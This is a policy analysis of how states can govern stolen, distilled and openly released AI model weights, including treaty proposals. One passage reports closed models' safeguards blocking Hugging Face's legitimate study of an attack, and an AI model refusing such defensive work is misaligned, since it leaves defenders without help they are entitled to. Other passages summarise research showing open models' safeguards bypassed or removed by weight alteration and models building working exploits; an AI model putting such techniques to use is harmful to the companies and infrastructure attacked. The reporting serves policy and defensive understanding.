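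Trade secret law already covers buyers of stolen weights in many countries, but mostly through private lawsuits. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires criminal penalties for deliberate commercial counterfeiting and copyright piracy, but not for trade secret theft. The United States does make it a crime to steal a trade secret for a foreign government's benefit. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over confidential files about the company's AI technology. Such a prosecution can therefore succeed, but Ding was in the United States and the files were not model weights.

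A state that wants to try a suspect who is abroad must first have them extradited. States usually extradite only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a gap in the host's law can block the request. Many also refuse to hand over their own citizens. If the host refuses for that reason, the Budapest Convention requires it, at the requesting state's request, to put the case to its own prosecutors, who decide as they would for any serious offence.

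None of this works well against a government's own agents. If the host state's intelligence service took the weights, that state's police will not arrest those responsible, and governments still disagree about whether such a theft violates international law. The victim's state can then only use diplomacy and sanctions, or complain that the host broke a promise, such as the one China and the United States made in 2015 on commercial cyber theft.

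### Export controls on the weights themselves

The Biden administration's January 2025 framework covered weights as well as chips. It created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and would have required a licence to send them to most countries. The category exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one.

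Because thieves do not apply for export licences, the category would mainly have helped after a theft, by giving prosecutors a further charge and officials clearer grounds to blacklist a foreign company that dealt in the stolen file. It would also have made developers think carefully about where they stored their models. But the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply. Its threshold would now have the same weakness as California's.

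On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and both returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This worked because Anthropic still controlled the models and obeyed American law. If a stolen copy were on a server abroad, the developer would not control it and whoever held it would not be obeying American law. An American licence requirement gives a host state's police no authority, so the state needs its own law to act against such a copy.

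### Why distillation needs a different response

Distillation takes only a model's answers, which the company doing it usually collects through ordinary-looking accounts, but American officials often describe it as theft. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called it "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

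The United States has taken this complaint to other governments, starting with a State Department cable in April 2026. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms…* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published a report accusing laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

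Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals…* (2026), which describes the talks, notes that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from using it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

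China is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, which developers routinely use on their own models. The American complaint is stronger where a company has used false identities to get round a ban on its access, because that is deception whether or not distillation is acceptable. The provenance tests could mislead a foreign government that receives such a complaint. A test that compares only answers might flag a distilled model as a copy, because it imitates the original's answers, but comparing the weights should show that the two models began separately.

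When a government reports a stolen model, the host state should ask whether anyone actually took the weights. If nobody did, the host may still need to find out who rented the chips. Kratsios said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If the chips were in Thailand, the Thai government could check the data centre's customer records and enforce any licensing requirement in Thai law without deciding whether distillation is theft.

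## Limiting the misuse of openly released models

Police can seize a model because it was stolen, but that reason doesn't apply to openly released models, which are lawful to hold almost everywhere. Even the short-lived American export controls on model weights exempted published files. A government that wants to limit the harm therefore has to target the developer's decision to release the model, the websites that host the file, the companies that rent out computing power, or the crimes people commit with the model.

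Only action before a model's release can keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, and usually only the developer's own government can require such action. Most countries therefore rely on the governments of China or the United States, whose companies make most of the strongest open models.

### How well open models can hack

Much of the recent evidence concerns hacking, which researchers can test safely by giving a model flawed software in a sealed environment. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Z.ai's own figures comparing it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on a test of finding and confirming security flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but lower on turning flaws into working attacks (54.4 per cent against 78).

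Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports more of the results. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack a component of Google's Chrome browser, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56. After the testers altered GLM-5.3's weights, its refusal rate on two sets of harmful requests fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 per cent on one and about 2 per cent on the other, with little loss of general scientific ability. Within days of the model's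 launch, several developers had released their own altered versions.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The researcher knew which flaws to give the model, so an amateur might not do as well.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and benefits if governments distrust open ones. However, government testers have reached similar conclusions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

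Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones depend on the tests. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two earlier Chinese models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. UK AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that does well there might still fail against a well-guarded company.

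Some open models are strong overall but weaker at hacking. In a joint test in July, CAISI and UK AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test, of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of break-in, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did better than Kimi K3, partly because Z.ai trained it for this work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let it practise finding vulnerabilities. A government can therefore reasonably ask a developer what it trained a model to do, as well as how large the training run was.

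### What a state of origin can ask before release

A state of origin can require tests before a model's weights are released, and make release depend on the results. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model can do without them. Otherwise the tests may miss a harmful ability because the model refuses requests to use it, and anyone could use that ability soon after release.

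Foreign governments can sometimes test a model before its weights are released, too. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, when Moonshot already offered it as an online service. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But neither government could have made Moonshot delay the release, even if the results had been worse. The American framework for pre-release testing, set up by an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary and was written for American developers.

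**Removing dangerous training data.** A developer can leave out material that teaches a dangerous skill. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) puts the predecessor's score at 33 per cent. Without the measures, the score would therefore have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next; the measures reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

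A model that can write and repair complicated software has probably already learned much of what it needs to break into it. Dangerous biology overlaps less with ordinary skills. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered it out of the training data for a set of fairly small models, which then resisted attempts to teach it back with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with the question, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

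Moonshot kept its place among open models despite filtering. Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the weights became public on 4 November and that K3.1 Pro led the open models on an independent index a month later. A government that asks other developers to filter can cite this example when they object that they would fall behind.

**Staged release.** Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is enough time for defenders to find some flaws, but rarely enough for a hospital or power company to install the fixes. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic never published, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

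A company that chooses to wait longer before releasing a model's weights may lose customers to a rival that does not. A state of origin could remove much of this disadvantage by imposing the same waiting rules on all its developers, with longer waits for models that do better on hacking tests. Developers could still complain that foreign competitors do not have to wait.

**Safeguards that resist alteration.** The most attractive solution would be a model that stays safe even after a user changes its weights, but developers do not yet know how to build one reliably. UK AISI notes that training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse. Researchers have proposed many stronger methods, but *TamperBench* (2026) found them hard to compare because each group had chosen its own attacks and measurements. It introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models under nine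 kinds of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reached the conclusion in its title. A regulator should welcome such safeguards as an extra obstacle for amateurs, but should not treat them as a reason to skip the other three measures.

### What a host state can do after release

After release, the host state has to deal with people who already have the model weights. The available measures would work better against some of the three crimes in case (c) than against others.

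| Measure | Fraudulent messages | Power company break-in | Forged video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on model repositories | Very little: small, older models are good enough | May delay a group that wants the newest model | Keeps ready-made tools from some casual users |
| Duties on companies that run open models for customers | Catches gangs that use such a service | Catches careless attackers | Catches some forgeries as users make them |
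| Customer checks on rented chips | Little: the gang needs few chips or none | May identify the customer after the attack | Little |
| Criminal law on use | Strong once police have a suspect | Strong once police have a suspect | Depends on whether the host's law covers the forgery |
| Warnings between neighbours | Helps banks and police recognise the fraud | Can stop an attack still in preparation | Helps broadcasters check quickly |
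| Stronger defences | Banks can delay suspicious payments | Repairs close the flaws the model would use | Officials can deny the forgery through a channel people trust |

**Repositories** are the websites from which people download models, and the best known in the West is Hugging Face. A government could require a repository to identify people who upload altered models, remove versions advertised for crime, and keep records for the police. Such a law would be easiest to enforce in the country where the repository has its offices. Other states can order local internet companies to block the site, but this would also cut off their own universities and businesses, and criminals could still get the file elsewhere.

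Licence terms can also limit some misuse. Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, which reputable hosting companies are likely to obey, but fear of breaching copyright will not deter a gang planning to break into a power company.

**Cloud firms.** Many people use open models through a company that runs them, and this company can see what its customers ask for, much as the developer of a closed model can. A host state could require such companies to screen for obvious attacks, close abusive accounts and report serious cases. This would restore some of the control that the developer gave up, but only over people who use such a service.

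More careful criminals will run the model privately. Saxe's main worry in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is that private AI agents could help criminals at many stages of an attack, with one person managing a team of agents. If the criminals rent bare machines, the cloud firm sees their account and bill but not the requests they send to the model.

The state can still require an identity check for large rentals. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that running the full GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power, so a rule covering anyone who rents a whole server of advanced chips for more than a few days would reach many of its private users. Even a very capable model needs only a couple of servers, so nearly all the renters checked would be lawful businesses. The check would therefore help mainly after an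 attack, once a neighbour reports which machine it came from. A rental threshold set for the full model could also miss smaller ones, such as the Flash version that built an attack for $20.40.

Fraud and computer intrusion are already crimes in most countries, whatever tool the criminal uses, so a host state may need few new offences. Somebody who alters a model and gives it to others without attacking anyone is harder to prosecute. The Budapest Convention requires members to punish people who knowingly distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if they intend others to use it that way. A general-purpose model with its refusals removed may not meet the "primarily" test, because it can still do ordinary tasks such as writing letters and translating. Security researchers use altered models too, and a law that punished possession would mostly affect them. Prosecutors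 have a stronger case if the seller advertised the model to fraudsters.

**Warnings to neighbours.** Governments can warn each other about a group or about a model. A warning about a group needs to be as specific as one about stolen weights. Every country can use a warning about a model to learn what attackers can now do. Japan's institute published its detailed report on GLM-5.3 on 30 October, more than two months after the model's launch. A country without a testing institute can use that report for free, though it would have been more useful before the weights came out.

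**Stronger defences.** A power company that fixes security flaws in its software is better protected against attackers in any country, including those whose governments ignore requests for cooperation. UK AISI describes the months before open models catch up with closed ones as preparation time for defenders. This gap of four to seven months is long enough to install ordinary updates but not to replace the control system of an old power station. Neighbours that share an electricity grid therefore have a reason to help pay for each other's repairs.

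### The dispute over openness

On 24 July 2026 more than 25 American technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The early signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI joined two days later. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) sets out their arguments. The companies say that hospitals, universities and small firms cannot afford to train leading models or to pay for the best closed ones for every task. They argue that open models give these users cheaper options, let them change suppliers, and create competition among developers and makers of chips and software. They also make the familiar arguments that open models protect privacy and that outside scrutiny makes them safer.

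Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models, so the letter also serves their business. Still, an incident earlier that month supports its argument about safety. After OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to study the attack. The closed models' safeguards blocked the work, according to a security specialist quoted by SecureWorld, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model running on its own machines.

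The case for independence grew stronger after the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that businesses abroad began to doubt whether they could rely on American suppliers. But a hospital in Jakarta that runs an open model on its own servers still depends on a foreign company for the next version, and may not know how the company trained the current one. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* warns that users might not notice if such a model sent their data abroad.

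Supporters of limits answer that nobody can take back an open model. The industry letter replies that intruders can also breach closed models and misuse them. This is true, but the developer of a closed model can usually stop the misuse. The letter's comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Honest users of open software become safer by installing a repair when researchers find a fault. But if researchers find that an open model helps burglars, releasing a corrected version does not stop the burglars from using the old one.

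Both sides accept that most open models do more good than harm, and they disagree mainly about the few strongest. OpenAI seems to see both sides. It signed the letter in July, and when GLM-5.3 appeared a few weeks later, its president warned about the threat from more capable hacking models. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a sensible start but a weak limit, because the frontier includes closed models that only vetted organisations may use. Moonshot could release a model that matches those closed models without breaking its limit, and criminals would gain capabilities they did not have before. Under a stricter rule, developers would compare a new model with what the public can already download, and delay release if the difference is large.

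### Whether the United States will restrict Chinese models

Few of the American complaints about Chinese open models concern case (c). In July, the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions or an Entity List designation could follow if such copying amounted to theft. The White House published no technical evidence, and several researchers doubted that distillation could explain the model's abilities. Members of Congress were also considering limits on open weights that month, according to SecureWorld.

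The threatened penalties would do little about files that are already public. The Entity List does not stop Americans from downloading a listed company's models. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on that list in January 2025, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.3 publicly 19 months later. Sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to do business with the developer, which might persuade American repositories to remove its models. Restricting American open models instead would leave many users with only the Chinese ones.

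American policy has so far put more pressure on the training of future models than on the use of published ones. Neither the US government's wider accusations of distillation in September nor its November rule on rented chips forbids anyone to download a Chinese model. Focusing on training is probably more realistic, but it does not help a neighbouring state against a gang that already has GLM-5.3.

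### A proposal for American and Chinese cooperation

In June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, proposed in The Wire China that the United States and China start with open-weight models in their talks on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to further talks when they met in Beijing. Loke and Casper argue that open models suit governments that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can download the weights and check whether they meet an agreed standard, so neither side has to admit inspectors or believe the other's reports.

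They also see common interests. Both governments want open models to spread and would face a public backlash after a serious incident. Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, even though the site is blocked in China, so neither country can manage the risk alone. China's internet regulator has urged developers to examine security flaws more carefully, and a Chinese think tank close to the government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

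Loke and Casper would begin with a technical working group rather than a treaty. Policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers, would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If this went well, the two countries could write shared standards for high-risk open models, use the group to clear up misunderstandings, and later discuss which abilities no developer should release.

Chinese developers and regulators have begun to take steps that such a standard could draw on. Z.ai has tried a staged release, and Moonshot has filtered its training data. In October the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that search for vulnerabilities. If the final rules covered published weights, China would be limiting its own open models for reasons that American officials would find hard to reject.

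The political obstacles are serious, and Loke and Casper acknowledge them. China values open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, while American officials fear losing control of the technology that other countries build on. Either side could write a safety standard that would also exclude the other's companies. The distillation dispute has increased suspicion since June, because an American request to delay a Chinese release now looks like part of a trade fight.

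Anyone can test an open model once it is released, but by then the results can no longer prevent misuse. Testing it earlier would require the developer to give a foreign government access to an unpublished model. The July test of Kimi K3 suggests a compromise in which the developer first offers the model online, lets foreign institutes test it there, and releases the weights after an agreed wait. The institutes would not need the weights for these tests, but without them they could not fully examine how a modified version might behave.

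A two-country group would exclude other countries that suffer from misuse. Those countries could still ask both governments to share test results with them before a model is released, which would give a power company in a third country the same warning as one in California or Guangdong.

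## Obligations that have been proposed for host states

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several agreements that would give host states binding duties over AI, but no government has adopted any of them. Many of these researchers worry most that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could escape human control and cause human extinction. Their drafts therefore focus on preventing anyone from training such a model, and do much less to stop people from misusing existing models.

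*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a new organisation certify countries and that its members restrict trade with uncertified ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which large training runs could continue unless auditors found the risks unacceptable. The most detailed plan is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

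A fifth text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), is already law. It obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups, and could be a template for obligations on AI.

| Proposal | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | What the host state must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | States that join | A model trained with more than 10^21 FLOP (regulation) or 10^24 FLOP (ban) | Ban the development, transfer, possession and use of models above the cap; report where large groups of chips are | The state itself, until members set up an agency | The state reports suspects to the UN Security Council; states negotiate over disputes |
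| Trager and colleagues | States that want a certificate | For example, a model above 10^24 FLOP or a data centre with more than 1,000 chips | License developers and data centres; restrict trade with uncertified countries | A new organisation checks the state, and the state checks its companies | Loss of the certificate, and with it access to chips and markets |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States that join | Training above a computing threshold | Have developers' models, information security and management audited | A network of AI safety institutes | The institutes can pause development |
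| Scher and colleagues | States that join, though outsiders also face enforcement | Training above 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Ban training above 10^24 FLOP; declare chips and keep them in monitored sites | An international technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force |
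| Resolution 1540 | Every UN member | Private groups' access to weapons of mass destruction | Pass criminal laws; secure materials; control borders and exports | A Security Council committee, mainly from states' own reports | No fixed penalty, but the Council can take further decisions |

Proposed limits on training compute vary widely. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed plans that would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a threshold. The outright bans in those four begin at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A ban at 10^24 would have stopped DeepSeek-R1 and the open research project Marin, while a ban at 10^27 would have allowed Grok 4, the largest known training run.

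How a rule defines FLOP matters as much as the number it sets. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that it had performed hardly any FLOP. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### What the MIRI draft would require

Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would not restrict those below 10^22. Anyone planning a run between these limits would need approval. The host government would notify an international technical body before the run began, submit the code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the body's staff supervised access to the training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be in the building and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques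 on an approved list. A government that discovered a run above the limits would have to report it and halt it.

A second set of rules covers chips. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored site. This limit is about one forty-seventh of that in the American rule on rented chips. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. They calculate that such a cluster would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With the more cautious speed estimate used earlier in this reference, it would take about 18 days and five years, respectively.

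A university with three servers of eight H100s each would have to accept monitoring or move its chips to a site that is already monitored, where it would still own them and could use them over a network. The government would update its list of clusters at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the list until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed.

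The agreement gives members 120 days to find, list and consolidate every covered cluster, but the drafters' own timetable suggests that many host states would struggle to do so. The timetable, set out in an appendix, expects members to register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day, those of 100 by day 100, and those of 16 only in the second year. A government that followed it would breach the agreement for at least eight months. Its neighbours might not notice, because satellites can reliably find data centres only above about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

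Monitors would trace new chips from the factory through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, while the technical body would normally refuse sales to non-members. This access to chips is the main reward for joining, and a strong one for a country such as Malaysia, whose data centres depend on imported chips. Companies in non-member states could still rent chips inside member states, where monitors would watch how the chips were used, but the drafters suggest that members could ban this too.

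### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A council initially made up of the United States and China could then demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, members could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. A state that took such action would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the operation to take territory or change a government.

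These powers would also apply to non-members. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. If a company in a non-member state trained a translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, that state could therefore face measures designed for a threat to all human life, although the draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate.

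This is the legally weakest part of the draft. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right concerns armed attacks, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. They answer that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, and that stating the consequences openly makes deterrence more effective and abuse less likely. Someone who accepts the danger might still doubt that the safeguards are adequate. The council would review each operation afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

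A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable all its covered clusters and chip-making equipment. Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009 is a milder precedent from nuclear diplomacy. It encourages suppliers of nuclear material and equipment to reserve a right to their return if the buyer withdraws from its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, or if the agency's board finds that the buyer has broken the agreement.

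### Certifying countries or auditing developers

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries and leave each government to inspect its own companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. Similar systems exist in aviation and shipping. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, likewise puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list.

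Under one proposal, a certified country would license large models, the companies that train them and the bigger data centres. A data centre that rented chips to an unlicensed developer would face penalties and could lose its licence. Licensed data centres would also have to account for every chip they bought, guard their customers' models against theft, and report anyone who trained a frontier model or used one for high-risk purposes.

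Under a plan proposed by Trager and colleagues, certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them chips. Governments often fail to punish rule-breakers because each hopes that others will do it. The plan reduces this problem by making the trade bans a condition of certification, so every member would already have them in its law. The chip ban looks practical because few companies make advanced chips. The import ban looks impractical because a customs officer inspecting a shipment of chairs cannot tell whether the designer used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that if one important market left, others might follow.

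The conditional treaty would interfere less with ordinary development. Scholefield and colleagues would let a developer train above the threshold if audits of the model, its security and the company's management found no unacceptable risk. The treaty would therefore rely heavily on these audits, but they quote the British government's AI institute as stating that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A host state without such an institute would also have to trust one abroad.

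### How the plans deal with the three cases

All four plans would help against unlicensed training, and the MIRI draft goes furthest. If a company divided a large run among ten countries, each government might find a share below its national limit, but the technical body would have every country's list of chips and could add the shares together. Even training over the internet would be partly visible. A server with eight B200 chips, the minimum for taking part in the Covenant-72B project, is about as fast as 18 H100s, so its owner would have to declare it. Home computers with consumer graphics cards would not have to be declared. The draft also covers banned research in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would have to stop their part of the work.

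None of the MIRI draft's 15 articles requires a state to search for a stolen model, return it or delete it. The limit on unmonitored chips would also let a thief run a large model without telling anyone. Monitoring starts only above 16 H100-equivalents, and 16 H100s, in two ordinary servers, are enough to run a model with a trillion weights, as calculated earlier. The draft mentions lowering the limit to eight, but eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, and the same model takes up 500 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight instead of 8, with some loss of quality.

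The limit is also looser than it looks because it is based on speed, which Scher and colleagues consider more important than memory for training. But running a finished model requires enough memory to hold it. The H200 has the same speed rating as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 H200s hold about 2,250 gigabytes, enough for Kimi K3's 1,500 gigabytes of weights.

A thief who used a larger, monitored site might not be caught either, because the monitors would mainly look for forbidden training and the draft lets people keep running existing models. Its authors acknowledge that their framework focuses on training, and that a model able to cause a catastrophe just by being run would require more invasive controls.

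They are equally frank about open weights. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit, many of them openly released, and the drafters accept that nobody can prevent people from using the released ones. They would instead ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. This might stop a company from turning an old model into a much stronger one, but it would not stop a criminal from removing a model's safeguards. Suppose he fine-tunes a trillion-weight model on 300 million tokens, the largest amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, and that every weight is in use:

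**6 × 10^12 weights × 3 × 10^8 tokens = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP**

This is less than a fifth of the threshold for monitoring, and the figure is lower still for most large models because they use only some of their weights for each token.

Miotti's older and shorter draft covers both stolen and open models, because members would have to prohibit the possession, transfer and use of anything above the cap. However, it gives them few means of doing this, and a government could comply by passing a law that it had no realistic way to enforce. Members would test emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but the draft's example is to withdraw online access, which would not affect copies that people already hold. The ban would also cover every hospital or university that had lawfully downloaded DeepSeek-R1.

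The licences that Trager and colleagues describe would do more against a thief who rents computing power, because they apply to the data centre however few chips each customer uses. If a thief rented two servers in a large data centre, the operator would have to report any high-risk use it knew about, but no licence would apply if he bought the servers and kept them in an office. The plan also excludes military and intelligence systems, so it would not cover a host government whose own spies had stolen the weights.

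Newer work has not filled the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures from eight proposals into tables, but the tables have no category for stolen or released weights. Only two of the eight proposals would make companies that rent out computing power check who their customers are, although this is among the most useful things a host state could require. The short-lived American export control on closed models' weights was the first of its kind, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Loke and Casper proposed a working group on open models to the United States and China, which would discuss standards before anyone wrote duties for other states.

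A state that wants to deal with stolen weights needs a rule about the weights themselves, rather than lower thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Puri's findings that models well below the usual thresholds can be dangerous, but that limits low enough to catch them would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

### Resolution 1540 as a template

Resolution 1540 restricts what private people may hold. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member state without each one's signature. States may not support private groups that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for such groups to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use these weapons, or to help or finance others who do. They must also account for dangerous materials, guard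 them, police their borders, and control exports, transit and related services such as finance and transport.

In the resolution, the Council asked each state for a first report within six months and invited richer states to help those that lacked laws, money or experience. It set up a committee for two years to examine the reports and has since renewed it several times, most recently until 2032. Nearly every member state has reported at least once, but the reports mostly list laws and agencies, so they don't prove that the police use the laws. The committee works by consensus, so one Council member can hold up its plans or the appointment of its experts. Disputes among the permanent members have slowed it in recent years.

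A similar resolution on AI could suit stolen weights well. Every state would have to criminalize knowingly possessing, selling or running stolen weights. This would close the gap that the Budapest Convention leaves for people who merely hold stolen data. States would also have to make companies guard the weights of powerful models, and the duty to control services could extend to renting out chips for a stolen model. Border checks would be of little use because most copies would arrive over a network.

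Controls designed for nuclear material fit open model weights badly. Nuclear material is scarce, and governments broadly agree on which items are dangerous, but anyone may lawfully download an open model, and nearly all its users are harmless. A duty to keep open weights from all private groups would amount to a worldwide ban on open release. The United States and China could each veto such a duty in the UN Security Council, but they might accept a narrower one to punish anyone who knowingly supplies an altered model for an attack.

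The template also does not clearly cover theft by states. It defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority, so an intelligence service could claim that its criminal provisions do not apply. Smaller countries may also object to 15 governments writing criminal law for the whole world. They had the same reason to object in 2004, but the danger from nuclear terrorism was easier to agree on.

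### What host states might object to

Under the MIRI draft, a host state would give up much control to the United States and China, which could change the agreement for all members whenever they both agreed. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would need the consent of both powers, so either could refuse one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can act quickly. They would let the council add members and have council members pay the regular budget. Their argument is practical, but a country such as Indonesia or Brazil could fairly object that it would have to accept inspections that the United States could refuse.

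Trager and colleagues would give such governments more say, with board seats for countries that have no leading AI company. Local officials would inspect local firms, and this would also keep trade secrets away from foreign inspectors. But outsiders would have to trust those officials, and a complicit government could protect a favoured company until the next review of its certificate.

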